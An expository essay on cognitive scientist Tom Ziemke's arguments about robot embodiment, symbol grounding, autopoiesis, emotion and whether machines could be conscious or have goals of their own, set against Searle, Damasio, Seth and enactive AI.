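# Tom Ziemke on embodiment, life and the limits of robot consciousness

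## Who is Tom Ziemke, and why did he ask whether robots are embodied?

Tom Ziemke is a cognitive scientist at Linköping University in Sweden. Since the late 1990s he has argued that a robot's body differs in kind from a living one, and that this difference affects whether anything can mean something to a robot. He trained in computer science and informatics. In an interview with ELLIIT, a research network of four Swedish universities, he said he started with neural networks for interpreting radar images, then used neural networks and robots as models of human cognition, and now studies how people interpret and misinterpret robots and AI. During the modelling work he was at the University of Skövde, where he worked on robots whose control systems learn or evolve. He received his doctorate from the University of Sheffield in 2000. Linköping University's staff page, *Tom Ziemke*, lists him as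 professor of cognitive systems since 2016 and head of the Cognition and Interaction Lab.

Embodiment, the central idea of his early work, is the role a body plays in a mind. For about three decades from the 1950s, most researchers in artificial intelligence treated the mind as a kind of program and the body as an implementation detail. From the mid-1980s a growing number rejected this view and turned to robots, which sense and act in real surroundings. Many of them thought that having a body was enough for a robot to escape the best-known objections to machine minds. Ziemke, who built such robots himself, doubted this. He raised the doubt in a 2001 paper, "Are Robots Embodied?", and a later paper is titled "Robots Are Not Embodied!"

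### The Chinese Room and the grounding problem

The objection that mattered most to Ziemke came from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. When Chinese writing comes in under the door, the person matches the shapes against the rules and passes other shapes back out. Readers outside may take this for a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the thesis that a suitable program is a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying minds.

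One reply is to give the program a body. If the computer is inside a robot, with a camera for input and motors for output, its symbols will have causes and effects in the world. Searle considered this "robot reply" in the same paper and rejected it because the camera's signals would reach the person in the room as more meaningless shapes, and the person might be moving the robot's arms without knowing it.

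In *Are Robots Embodied?* (2001), Ziemke reads Searle more generously than that. He attributes the lack of understanding to a lack of causal connections between symbols and the world, and takes Searle to have recommended that AI work with physical machines that perceive, act and learn. On this reading, robotics roughly followed Searle's recommendation. But Ziemke ends the paper by agreeing with Searle that robots still lack understanding, so they must be missing more than causal connections, and in much of his early work he tries to identify what.

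This difficulty is usually called the grounding problem, the question of how a system's internal states can mean something to the system itself and not only to its designer. Ziemke's simplest example, quoted by Crisp (2001) in *Re: Ziemke: Rethinking Grounding*, is a pocket calculator. Its digits are about numbers only because people read them that way, whereas your thoughts are your own. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, describe the same gap in traditional AI programs. A programmer has a concept of a chair and picks a symbol to stand for it, but the symbol is connected to actual chairs only through the programmer's mind. Describing chairs as things to sit on would not help a robot on wheels, because it cannot sit.

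Ziemke set out his own diagnosis in "Rethinking Grounding", published as a conference paper in 1997 and as a book chapter in 1999. Kyriacou (2001) quotes the earlier version at length in *Ziemke: Rethinking Grounding*. Ziemke observed that proposals for grounding agree that causal connections must link the machine to the world without a human intermediary, but differ on what to connect to what.

One camp tries to connect internal symbols to sensory input. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, proposed a hybrid system in which a network sorts sensory input into elementary categories such as "horse" and "striped", which a symbol system can combine into "zebra". Ziemke's test case was a program by Regier that learned to label the spatial relation between two objects with words like "on" and "into". Ziemke granted that the labels might count as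 grounded, but argued that the act of labelling could not, because the program had no use for its labels and any sense we saw in what it did was "parasitic on the interpretation in our heads". He also argued that the mechanism that produced the labels was grounded only in Regier's ideas about design.

The other camp connects the robot's behaviour to the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built controllers out of simple modules. For example, one drives the robot forward, and another overrides it and turns the robot away when an obstacle appears. The robot's movements respond to the world, but the arrangement of modules does not, since an engineer arrived at it by trial and error. If a neural network replaces the modules, the robot can learn the connection strengths, but the designer still chooses the number of units and layers. Sensors and motors therefore connect a robot to its surroundings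 without making what passes through that connection the robot's own.

Ziemke contrasted robots with animals, whose bodies and surroundings have shaped each other. Bees see ultraviolet light, and flowers reflect it in matching patterns. The typical robot carries ultrasonic and infrared sensors because its designers or buyers thought them useful. Shaw (2000), in *Ziemke on "Rethinking Grounding"*, found this excessive, because he could hardly see how having ultrasonic sensors would hinder a robot's cognition, whoever chose them. The objection has force. A bee did not choose its eyes either, and a sensor's origin is separate from what it does for the animal or robot that has it. "Rethinking Grounding" tends to conflate the two. The complaint about Regier's labels is stronger because it concerns their use, not their origin. It would make no difference to the program if every label were wrong.

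Ziemke developed that thought in a 2001 article on the construction of "reality" in the robot. He drew on constructivism, the view that knowers build their knowledge instead of copying it from the world. Constructivists judge a concept by its viability, meaning whether it keeps fitting the knower's experience. A learning robot also builds something like such concepts. But an organism's survival is closely tied to this fit, since an animal whose expectations fail badly enough will die. Robots face no similar consequence, so someone outside has to judge whether their expectations are any good. Ziemke still saw a scientific use for such robots, and *Cybernetics and embodied cognition*, from 2005, uses a simple robot model to illustrate how memory constructs and anticipates.

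### Five senses of embodiment

By 2001 researchers were using "embodied" in so many ways that the shared word hid their disagreement about which kinds of body qualified. In "Are Robots Embodied?" Ziemke distinguished five senses of the word by the kind of body each requires.

The loosest notion of embodiment is structural coupling. In 1999, Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues defined a system X as embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the state of the other. Software can meet this condition. Their own example was a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which meets it because the wind wears at the rock and the rock diverts the wind. Few cognitive scientists would look for cognition in a rock, so the definition, though exact, does not separate cognitive systems from other things.

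Historical embodiment adds the requirement that a system's present form reflect a history of interaction with its surroundings, as an animal's body reflects its evolution and growth. The system need not be physical. Riegler, whose definition Ziemke cites, allowed that a computer program might qualify if it had organised itself and gained competence in the setting where it developed.

Physical embodiment requires a material body. This excludes software agents but again includes the granite, along with the chairs and tables that Ziemke adds as examples in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003). Brooks's version is narrower because it requires sensors and motors. Ziemke did not count it as a separate sense because he saw no clear way to distinguish a sensor from any other channel through which the world disturbs a system. *Embodied AI as science* also argues that many researchers in embodied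 AI overemphasize physicality, which is only one of the differences between natural thinkers and programs.

Ziemke coined the term "organismoid" embodiment for having a body that resembles an organism's in form or in its capacities for sensing and moving. The resemblance can be slight. To model how female crickets find a singing male, Lund, Webb and Hallam fitted a small wheeled robot with two microphones, set as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing helped pick out the right sound frequencies, so the robot needed less internal processing. The robot otherwise looked nothing like a cricket. Humanoid robots such as Cog are at the other end of the range. Brooks's group built Cog on the reasoning that human-level cognition needs a human-like body.

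The strictest sense, organismic embodiment, requires a living body.

These senses are only partly nested. Organismic embodiment is a special case of both historical embodiment and organismoid embodiment, and the latter is a special case of physical embodiment. Physical and historical embodiment both fall within structural coupling, but neither contains the other. The granite has a body but lacks the relevant history, while Riegler's self-organised program would have that history without a body. A robot can therefore be embodied in the other four senses without being organismically embodied. The 2003 paper adds a sixth sense, social embodiment, for the role of postures, gestures and facial expressions in social interaction. Ziemke treats it as cutting across the other five, since it concerns what bodies do in company and leaves open what kind of body is needed.

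### The watch and the newt

His reasons for keeping robots out of the last category come from two bodies of biological theory. The older is the work of Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), who objected to explaining animals as machines that merely react to stimuli. He held that each animal lives in an *Umwelt*, the world as it has significance for that animal. Ziemke and Sharkey retell his example of the tick, which hangs on a branch until butyric acid from a mammal's skin makes it drop. The touch of hair then makes it crawl, and warmth makes it bore into the skin for blood. The mammal gives off hundreds of other stimuli, but none of them is part of the tick's *Umwelt*. Von Uexküll accepted that each step is a reflex with a physical trigger, but he argued that the reflexes belong together as the activity of one subject, for which the acid is a sign of something it needs.

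He also thought that machines and animals form in opposite directions. A watchmaker first makes the hands, springs and cogs, then assembles them around a centre. A newt starts as one cell and forms its organs as it grows outward. The watch follows its maker's plan and depends on the maker for repairs, while the newt contains both its own plan and the material for carrying it out, and can mend some of its own damage. Ziemke sums up the contrast with von Uexküll's formula that machines act according to plans, while organisms are acting plans.

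Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela reached a similar view decades later, apparently without knowing von Uexküll's work. They called a living system autopoietic, or self-producing. A thermostat holds one variable steady, temperature, while an autopoietic system maintains its own organisation, the network of processes that makes its parts. Those parts in turn keep the network going. A cell, for example, continually replaces its molecules but remains the same cell. A car or a robot is allopoietic, meaning that factory processes make its components and its own operation produces something other than itself. Maturana and Varela concluded that only living systems are truly autonomous.

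Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and Ziemke's frequent co-author in these years, joined him in applying the contrast to Searle's question. Baxter's *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* (2007) summarises their 2001 paper on the subject. In mechanistic embodiment, cognition lies wholly in the control architecture of a machine that senses and acts. The idea descends from Charles Sherrington's studies of reflexes and Jacques Loeb's theory that stimuli directly steer an animal's movements. Its typical example is the pair of electronic tortoises that Grey Walter built around 1950, which sought or avoided light depending on their battery charge. Phenomenal embodiment is the embodiment of a subjective world, or Umwelt, and on this view cognition is a process of a living body.

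Sharkey and Ziemke argued that existing robots have neither phenomenal nor mechanistic embodiment in a sense strong enough for strong AI. In their view, robots lack phenomenal embodiment because they don't have living bodies. They used the story of Clever Hans to argue against mechanistic embodiment. Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof but was reacting to unintended cues from the people watching. They imagined a robot, "AutoHans", that turns towards light and away from obstacles. A visitor might say that it likes light and is afraid of bumping into walls. But the liking and fear are part of the visitor's description, just as the robot's goals are part of its builder's description. This leaves weak embodiment, in which researchers study a robot as if it were alive in order to learn about animals.

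### Robots that learn and evolve

Von Uexküll was thinking of clockwork when he said that machines cannot grow or alter their own rules. An obvious objection is that robots have changed since, and learning robots do alter their rules. Ziemke and Sharkey concede much of this. A robot with an adaptive network reacts according to its own past, much as von Uexküll required of organisms. Its internal signals are often private to it, in that the designer did not write them and may be unable to read them. Some controllers divide a task into parts by themselves, which makes them more like the newt than the watch. Lipson and Pollack had even evolved the shapes of robot bodies.

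Ziemke answers that people still set the standard of success. In Lipson and Pollack's work, the designs evolved inside a computer. The researchers then built the winning design from parts, and the finished robot's body neither grew nor adapted further. More generally, a person starts the process, decides what counts as doing well, and writes that decision into a fitness function, a reward or an error measure. The robot cricket moves towards the song as a real one does, but nobody supposes that it wants to mate. The song bears on the real insect's "life-task", whereas the robot has no such task except what observers read into it.

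The part of this answer about who set the standard is weak, for the same reason as the complaint about ultrasonic sensors. Natural selection set the standard for crickets, and it is as external to any one cricket as a fitness function is to a robot. The part about what failure does to the system is better. Walter's robot tortoises returned to their hutch to recharge, which looks like hunger, but a tortoise with a flat battery is still the same machine and can be recharged. A newt that goes unfed for long enough dies, because an organism has to keep succeeding in order to exist at all. Ziemke adds that a robot's body contributes little of its own, since its parts affect one another only mechanically and serve the program as an interface. In an animal, the nervous system is made of living cells like the rest of the body. Robots that their makers describe as embodied therefore still have the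 old division between hardware and software.

Ziemke goes too far when he writes that autonomy cannot be "put" into a system that does not already contain it. Taken strictly, that would rule out the origin of life, since the first cells must have come from chemistry that was not autonomous. His official conclusion is more careful. The 2001 paper limits it to "current technology", and in 2003 he says outright that artificial autopoietic systems remain possible, perhaps using self-repairing materials. His objection is therefore to a way of building machines rather than to everything artificial. What an artefact would need to have goals of its own is a further problem.

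### Competence and meaning

In this literature, the word "embodiment" covers two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a system without the right body will be unable to do certain things. The second is that nothing will mean anything to such a system, whatever it can do.

The case for humanoid robots rests mostly on the claim about competence. Linguist George Lakoff and philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. If understanding "grasping an idea" depends on having grasped things, a robot without a hand should have trouble with the phrase. Ziemke also quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1996 thought the odds were "overwhelming" against the prospect that a neural network without a body would generalise as people do. Such a network has no up or down, front or back, inside or outside, so Dreyfus concluded that it would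 need a humanoid body to learn its way around the human world.

As a forecast about performance, this has fared badly. Language models without bodies now converse, write software and prove mathematical theorems, including on problems that nobody prepared them for. A defender of Dreyfus can point out that they learned from text written by people with bodies, or that they do not generalise quite as people do. Both points may be true, but the expectation that a network would have to be put into a robot before it could get far was still wrong.

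This doesn't affect Ziemke's argument, which was not about performance. He could accept that a machine answers every question correctly and still ask whether the answers matter to it. That makes his claim about meaning hard to refute, and some would say too hard. Harnad (2000), in *Re: Ziemke on "Rethinking Grounding"*, agreed that robots must have bodies, since otherwise they would not be robots. He then asked what "individuality" and "functionality" could add to a robot that already had the full range of human abilities in the world. In his view, the test is whether a robot has those abilities, and there is no further biological ingredient to look for.

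For a while, Ziemke left the question open for robots. In *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (2002), he considered whether a humanoid that learned from its physical and social surroundings, as an infant does, might develop a human-like Umwelt. If the organismic view is right, a human shape and upbringing would not be enough without a living body. But even bacteria have living bodies, and Ziemke admitted in 2003 that equating cognition with life partly dodges the question of what makes the minds of humans and other higher animals interesting.

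## What does life have to do with consciousness?

In his early papers, Ziemke asked what could make a robot's internal states mean something to the robot. He later applied the contrast between living and manufactured bodies to the self and to consciousness in *What's Life Got to Do With It?* (2007), his chapter for a book on artificial consciousness. Consciousness here means experience. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. A robot might sort apples by colour without experiencing anything.

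Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008) reviewed the book chapter by chapter in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*. The reconstruction below follows their account of Ziemke's argument and adds some detail from Damasio's theory.

1. Organisms are autopoietic, so they construct themselves.
2. This affects what kind of self an organism has. In Ziemke's words, "the way an organism constructs itself also shapes the way it constructs its self".
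3. The self begins as a map of the living body. Ziemke takes this from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that the brain continuously maps the body's physical state while the organism deals with its surroundings. Damasio called the map the proto-self. It is not yet conscious.
4. Consciousness builds on the proto-self. Core consciousness, the sense of being present here and now, arises when the brain registers how some object is changing the body's state. Extended consciousness adds memory and anticipation, so that a person has a past and expects a future.
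5. Robots lack this base. They are allopoietic, so there is no self-constructing body from which a proto-self could develop.
6. An observer should therefore not take similar behaviour for a similar inner organisation. People call both animals and robots "autonomous agents", but Ziemke thinks the autonomy and the agency are fundamentally different in the two cases. His advice is *caveat spectator*, roughly "let the onlooker beware".

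The advice is sound, but behaviour can still be evidence. If a robot did something very hard to do without a detailed map of its own condition, we would have some reason to think it had such a map.

Ziemke's argument is weakest where it connects self-construction to the self. In Damasio's theory, the brain needs to map a body whose temperature, chemistry and posture vary but must stay within limits. The theory does not settle whether that body must also make its own parts. Suppose engineers built a robot that tracked heat, strain and charge throughout its frame, and whose every action depended on this running record. It would have a map of its bodily state, even though its body was made in a factory. Ziemke needs to explain why that map would not count. The most promising reason is that an organism falls apart if regulation fails, while the robot's limits are figures that an engineer chose.

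### Emotion as regulation of the body

The chapter treats the living body as central but doesn't explain how it affects perception and thought. Ziemke's papers on emotion offer a mechanism that starts from homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions such as temperature or energy within the limits needed for survival. A homeostatic process detects how far a variable has drifted from its desired value and uses that error to correct the variable.

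Damasio regarded emotion as a higher form of the same activity. Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke describe his hierarchy in *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*. The lowest level consists of metabolism, basic reflexes and the immune system. The next levels are behaviours linked to pleasure and pain, then drives such as hunger and curiosity, then emotions proper, such as fear and joy. The highest level is feelings, in which the brain perceives the state of the body together with a certain way of thinking.

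In *On the role of emotion in biological and robotic autonomy*, Ziemke (2008) used this picture to identify what robots lacked. Roboticists often gave their machines "emotions" by adding a variable named fear or happiness. Nothing in the robot's body depended on the variable, so the name reflected only the designer's intention. Ziemke wanted models that connect a robot's control system to the condition of its body as well as to its sensors and motors. A simple robot of this kind would have to keep its battery level within a certain range and would change its behaviour to do so.

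Ziemke and Lowe (2009), in *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures*, developed the idea within "Integrating Cognition, Emotion and Autonomy" (ICEA), a project funded by the European Commission. They described emotion as rooted in homeostatic regulation and as a way of organising the rest of the mind, which they called affective modulation. In hunger, for example, low blood sugar changes how an animal responds to what it senses, so that a smell it ignored an hour earlier now attracts it, even though low blood sugar carries no information about where food is.

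Their architecture pairs levels of bodily regulation with levels of behaviour. Reflexes go with simple approach and avoidance. Drives and emotions support longer sequences of action. At the top level, the system can simulate an action internally before carrying it out. The architecture is a schema that names the main parts and leaves their detailed design open.

Montebelli and his co-authors tested a small piece of it in simulation. They put a two-wheeled robot in a square arena with two identical lights. An invisible area under one of the lights, chosen at random, restored the robot's energy, which otherwise ran down steadily. The robot sensed its energy level, light and distance, and a very simple neural network turned these signals into wheel movements. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks that kept the energy above zero.

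The researchers then took the best robot and held its energy at fixed values, from empty to full. The robot mostly made wide loops between the two lights when its energy was low, mostly circled one of them when it was high, and combined the two patterns in between. The network had no memory and no separate mechanism for choosing between strategies. Because energy changed about ten times more slowly than the robot's ordinary exchanges with its surroundings, it carried information from the recent past and determined which strategy the robot used.

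In a second experiment, the lights sometimes flickered, and during those periods the recharging area drained energy. Networks evolved directly on this task produced a fixed route that passed slightly further from the lights when they flickered. The researchers also built a version with a component that recognised the flicker and switched the robot to a different rate of energy loss. This prediction altered the robot's simulated body, which in turn changed its behaviour. These robots approached the lights when they were steady and left promptly when they flickered. The task had become so easy that even a random search found robots that did well.

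So a slow bodily variable can do what one might have expected a planner to do. This result is useful for understanding control, but it doesn't bring the robot closer to feeling anything. The energy was a number that didn't power anything, and a robot kept driving in wide loops even when the researchers held its energy at zero.

### The living body beneath perception

Many researchers in embodied AI would accept all this as an improvement to robots and still think of the body as equipment for an essentially computational mind. *Embodied AI as science* calls this view robotic functionalism. On this view, the body connects internal representations to the world through sensors and motors. In *The Body of Knowledge* (2016), Ziemke argues that this leaves out a lower layer, the living body's regulation of itself. In his account, sensorimotor contact grounds cognition only because this self-regulation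 grounds sensorimotor contact.

Everyone agrees that perception guides action and that action changes what we perceive. A robot turning its camera has that loop too. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015), which Ziemke co-wrote, argues that in an organism this loop serves another one, through which the organism keeps itself going under conditions that would otherwise destroy it. Events have no value in themselves, but they acquire value for an organism because they threaten or support its continued existence, and its emotions register this. Fuchs (2020), in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind*, draws the same distinction and adds that without self-regulation a living body would be no different from a robot's.

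Vernon and his co-authors also revised the mechanism. Homeostasis corrects errors after they occur, but bodies often act earlier, through predictive regulation called allostasis. For example, the brain sends more blood to some of its own regions before they run short, and people adjust their posture before tissue damage becomes serious. This makes regulation look more like cognition, since both involve anticipation. It also weakens any sharp contrast with machines, because engineers know how to build systems that predict. The paper leaves open how far artificial systems could replicate these mechanisms.

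If the inner body matters to cognition, it should affect ordinary concepts. Ziemke argued that it does in work with Serge Thill on "rich embodiment", which counts internal bodily processes among the experiences that give words their meaning. Thill and Twomey (2016), in *What's on the Inside Counts*, use the example of "beautiful". Beautiful things have no consistent look or sound but may evoke a consistent feeling. Their own data are less direct evidence for this view, since the bodily measure that helped predict when children learn a word was how easily people can physically interact with the thing it names.

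### Must the body be alive?

Even if human consciousness depends on a self-regulating body, we would need a further argument to show that every conscious system needs a living body.

In the 2007 chapter, Ziemke says that autopoietic systems have a kind of autonomy that allopoietic ones lack, and that consciousness depends on it. One reviewer, in a paper by Aleksander and eight co-authors, objects that if an allopoietic system can never become autopoietic, then the only truly conscious machines we can build are biological ones. (Ziemke was one of the co-authors, but a single reviewer wrote each part and did not speak for the rest.) Maturana and Varela, however, defined autopoiesis by a system's organisation, not by what it is made of.

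I think the objection is much weaker once "biological" is defined. On Maturana and Varela's definition, a machine that produced and maintained itself would be alive, whatever it was made of. "Only biological machines can be conscious" would then restrict how a conscious machine is organised, but the machine could in principle be made of silicon or plastic. Ziemke had already allowed for artificial autopoietic (self-producing) systems in 2003. The reviewer does establish that Ziemke cannot rely on the difference between flesh and metal, and so has to show that self-production itself contributes something to consciousness.

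He may not have thought that anyone had shown this. In a 2008 summary of the first emotion paper, Baxter reports that self-production may not be sufficient for cognition, because interaction with the world is also needed, and that its necessity for self and consciousness is "not established". If the summary follows Ziemke closely, he treated the chapter's main claim as an open question a year later. In a footnote to their paper, Ziemke and Lowe also say they view cognition as grounded in self-maintenance in a broad sense, without a specific commitment to autopoiesis.

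Functionalists would go further and deny that self-production is necessary. They hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. What a system does includes how its internal states cause one another as well as how it behaves outwardly, so functionalists can accept the warning that similar behaviour may hide different mechanisms. They can also accept Damasio's theory. If the proto-self matters because it tracks the body, influences everything else and provides the background against which the brain registers change, then anything that plays those roles will do. Living tissue plays them because no other material was available to natural selection.

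The usual answer is that a simulated body would not feel, just as a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. A commenter in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated calculator really does add. The disagreement is then about whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as simulating addition does. Ziemke's argument gives some reason to think it would not, since hunger and fear are tied to physical processes that keep a body alive. But that tie may only reflect how feelings arose in animals, and Damasio's hierarchy does not rule that out.

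### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth addresses this dispute more directly than Ziemke did. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be carbon-based. He argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that some kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Digital computers follow step-by-step rules for manipulating symbols, and only the order of the steps matters. Brains also depend on exact timing, continuous electrical fields and chemicals that diffuse through tissue. Some biological functions, such as metabolism, require particular material properties. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

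Ziemke agrees with much of this. He and Seth both think that a self begins in the regulation of a living body, that impressive performance is not reliable evidence of a mind like ours, and that artificial life may be possible. Vernon, Ziemke and their co-authors also drew on Seth's earlier proposal that emotions come from the brain's predictions about the body's internal condition, and remarked that Seth was after "a larger quarry", consciousness.

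Seth and Ziemke differ mainly in where their doubts about machines begin. Seth separates intelligence from consciousness and is willing to call a machine intelligent because of what it can do, so his doubts begin with experience. Ziemke already questions whether a robot has cognition, goals or autonomy in the sense that an animal does. On consciousness, however, Seth makes the stronger claim. He argues that life is necessary for it, whereas Ziemke asserted something close to this in 2007 and then, on Baxter's account, left it unproven. Seth also has an argument against computation as such, which is missing from Ziemke's case from the body.

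The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply to Seth applies to both. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, he sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis, and adds that if it does, engineers could design standard AI systems to be minimally autopoietic. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, similarly suggests that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

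Ziemke could answer that a program which repairs its own files still relies on people for its chips and electricity, so it doesn't maintain the body it runs on. That seems right to me, but plants and bacteria do maintain their bodies, and few people are confident that they are conscious. If minimal self-maintenance in software is too easily achieved to matter, one has to explain why minimal self-maintenance in a cell matters so much more. Seth concedes, with "not necessarily all," that life alone may not be enough. Until someone says what else is needed, it is hard to know whether that would still depend on life.

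### From "current technology" to "always"

In 2001 Ziemke limited his verdict on robots to "current technology", but he has since put the contrast in more permanent terms. In his 2024 lecture slides, *AI and cognitive science need a divorce*, he writes that AI systems and robots have some access to the human world through data and sensors, but "will always have a fundamentally different perspective on things".

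The divorce in the title is between the two fields. Ziemke thinks many people in both believe, for historical reasons, that cognition is computation, and infer from this that human-like AI is possible. His "questionable quotes" include Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon got the date wrong, but that is weak evidence that machines can never do such work. Ziemke prefers to treat people and AI as complementary, each useful for what the other lacks.

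Ziemke supports "always" by arguing that human perception and action depend on our biological embodiment and our social situatedness, meaning our lives among other people. This is enough if he means only that AI will differ from us, because anything with a different kind of body and a different history will probably have a different perspective. But that is also true of bats, which most people think are conscious, so the difference alone doesn't show that AI can't be conscious.

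A stronger reading is that nothing will ever matter to an artificial system as things matter to an animal. To support it, Ziemke would have to rule out the artificial living systems that he accepted as possible in 2003, and the slides contain no argument against them. He could instead restrict "AI" to systems that only compute. But "always" would then depend on cognition not being computation, and here he says only that there are good reasons to find the computational view "questionable", which leaves open that it is true.

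The lecture is about cognition, and the word "consciousness" does not appear on the slides. Ziemke did not claim there that machines can never be conscious, so it is a mistake to cite the lecture for that view.

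## What would a machine need for its goals to be its own?

Ziemke accepted in 2003 that artificial living systems are possible. He gave his fullest account of what such a system would need in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), written with Tom Froese, then at the University of Sussex. Froese and Ziemke respond to Dreyfus, who had argued that things could matter to a machine as they matter to us only if its program included a detailed model of a body and motives like ours. Dreyfus thought this hopeless. Froese and Ziemke agree that nobody could fully model even the simplest organism's body, but they doubt that such a model would explain much. They ask instead what a body needs at minimum for anything to matter to it.

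Their answer draws on enactive cognitive science, a school Varela helped found, which traces the mind to the way living things keep themselves alive. It also draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought organisms differ from machines in needing to keep going in order to exist.

### Constitutive autonomy and adaptivity

A cell's metabolism, the chemical reactions inside it, produces both the molecules that carry out those reactions and the membrane around them. Without the membrane, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would stop. Metabolism and membrane each exist because of the other, and together they separate the cell from its surroundings.

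Froese and Ziemke argue that a machine would need constitutive autonomy for its goals to be its own. A system has this autonomy if its processes depend on one another to exist and together sustain it as a distinct individual, under conditions that would otherwise break it up. Autopoiesis is the chemical version, but the broader term can also cover other kinds of process. Varela applied it to nervous systems, immune systems and even societies.

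Their first requirement for a system to have goals of its own is constitutive autonomy. A cell's activity helps keep the cell going, whereas a thermostat maintains a temperature that someone else set.

Autonomy alone provides only a crude standard of good and bad. A system either maintains itself or it doesn't, so every event it survives is equally good. A fatal event has no significance for the system either, because the system no longer exists. To get degrees of better and worse, Froese and Ziemke add adaptivity, a concept from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. An adaptive system monitors whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and reverses a dangerous trend before it reaches them. It can then evaluate events by how they affect its own continuation, which Froese and Ziemke call sense-making. Their second requirement is that sense-making needs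 adaptivity. They argue that it also needs autonomy, since otherwise the limits would not be the system's own.

Two of their examples, both bacteria, show the difference between having a goal and sense-making. *Buchnera aphidicola* gets what it needs from surroundings that hardly change, and has almost no ability to adapt. *E. coli* tumbles at random until it detects a rising concentration of nutrients, which it then follows. On this account both would have a goal of their own, but only *E. coli* would do much sense-making.

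Each requirement leads to a design principle. First, the system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description". Second, it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within some limit of viability. Engineers can follow the second principle in a weak form by choosing the limit themselves, but in the strong form the limit has to follow from the system's self-production.

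Froese and Ziemke say that these requirements are necessary but not sufficient, and they expect work on emotion and social cognition to add more. The requirements concern agency and meaning, not consciousness as such. They do remark, borrowing Nagel's phrase, that there is nothing it is like to be a present-day robot. But they concede in a footnote that grounding meaning in metabolism doesn't follow by logical necessity, and that it leaves unexplained why there is experience at all.

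The account also assumes that a bacterium has goals in a sense that a thermostat does not. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that mainstream biology makes no such distinction. Biologists usually treat both as behaving *as if* they had goals, and explain the organism's behaviour by natural selection. Froese and Ziemke object that this can't explain what makes an agent's goals its own, but a biologist could answer that there is nothing more to explain in a bacterium. Following von Uexküll, Froese and Ziemke appeal to our experience of ourselves and other animals as acting for purposes. This is reasonable evidence about dogs but much weaker evidence about single cells, where their definition starts.

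### The robot on the table

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had argued that cognition doesn't require self-production. They define a system as cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it within a viability constraint. They imagined a robot that drives around on a table and must neither stop moving nor fall off. By their definition, the robot is cognitive as long as it succeeds, even though it doesn't produce itself.

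Froese and Ziemke also require the robot to stay on one half of the table. Under the definition, the robot now stops being cognitive whenever it crosses the middle. But crossing makes no difference to the robot. Only the experimenter has a reason to care which half it is on, so the norm belongs to the experimenter.

The risk that a fall might smash the robot doesn't make the original rule less arbitrary. A fall would also smash a vase, and nobody thinks a vase has the goal of staying on its shelf. Neither the vase nor the robot does anything to keep itself in existence from one moment to the next. The example is therefore a good objection to a definition that accepts any constraint, but it doesn't show that only self-production could make a constraint the robot's own. A robot that repaired its own damage would have to avoid bad falls to keep repairing itself, and the example doesn't settle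 whether that would be enough to make the constraint its own.

### The hard problem of enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke think nobody can build life from the outside, as a watchmaker builds a watch. Designers would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, and then hope that it does something they want. Artificial evolution does not seem to avoid this problem, because a person has to specify roughly what the evolving individuals are before selection can start. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI. It is separate from the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why there is experience at all.

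Their demand that the designer have "no direct influence at all" goes further than their own definition allows. The definition concerns how a system is organised now, and they say one can apply it without asking where the system came from. Suppose a chemist assembled a working bacterium molecule by molecule. It would then produce itself exactly as a natural one does, so it would meet the first principle despite having a designer. Direct design may be hopeless in practice for anything so intricate, but that doesn't affect whose goals the finished system would have.

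Purposeful artefacts are possible in principle on this account, although Froese and Ziemke accept that particular materials and flows of energy may matter. The account doesn't rule out conscious artefacts either, but a machine that met both requirements might still not be conscious, since the two are not sufficient even for agency.

### Simulated cells and robots that digest

According to Froese and Ziemke, nobody had built a system that met both requirements by 2009. Some systems met one of them, usually in simulation.

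Di Paolo's simulated robots had weak adaptivity. He evolved them to approach lights while keeping the firing rates of their artificial neurons within a fixed range. If a neuron left the range, its incoming connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which made the robots steer away from lights and pushed their neurons out of range. The connections changed, and some of the robots began to approach lights again, although they had not evolved to handle the swap. However, the range was an external standard, and its link with approaching lights was largely arbitrary, so a robot could in principle have brought its neurons back into range while still steering away from lights.

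To study autonomy, Ikegami and Suzuki simulated particles on a grid that formed a membrane, which kept breaking and being repaired from inside. When the raw material was more plentiful on one side, the whole cell drifted in that direction, because the membrane broke and mended more often on the far side. Nobody had programmed the cell to seek anything, and Froese and Ziemke regard it as a minimal model of goals that are a system's own. The cell cannot adjust how it drifts, so it lacks adaptivity. It is also only simulated, and enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous. Froese and Ziemke use simulations as tools for thinking, not as attempts at strong AI.

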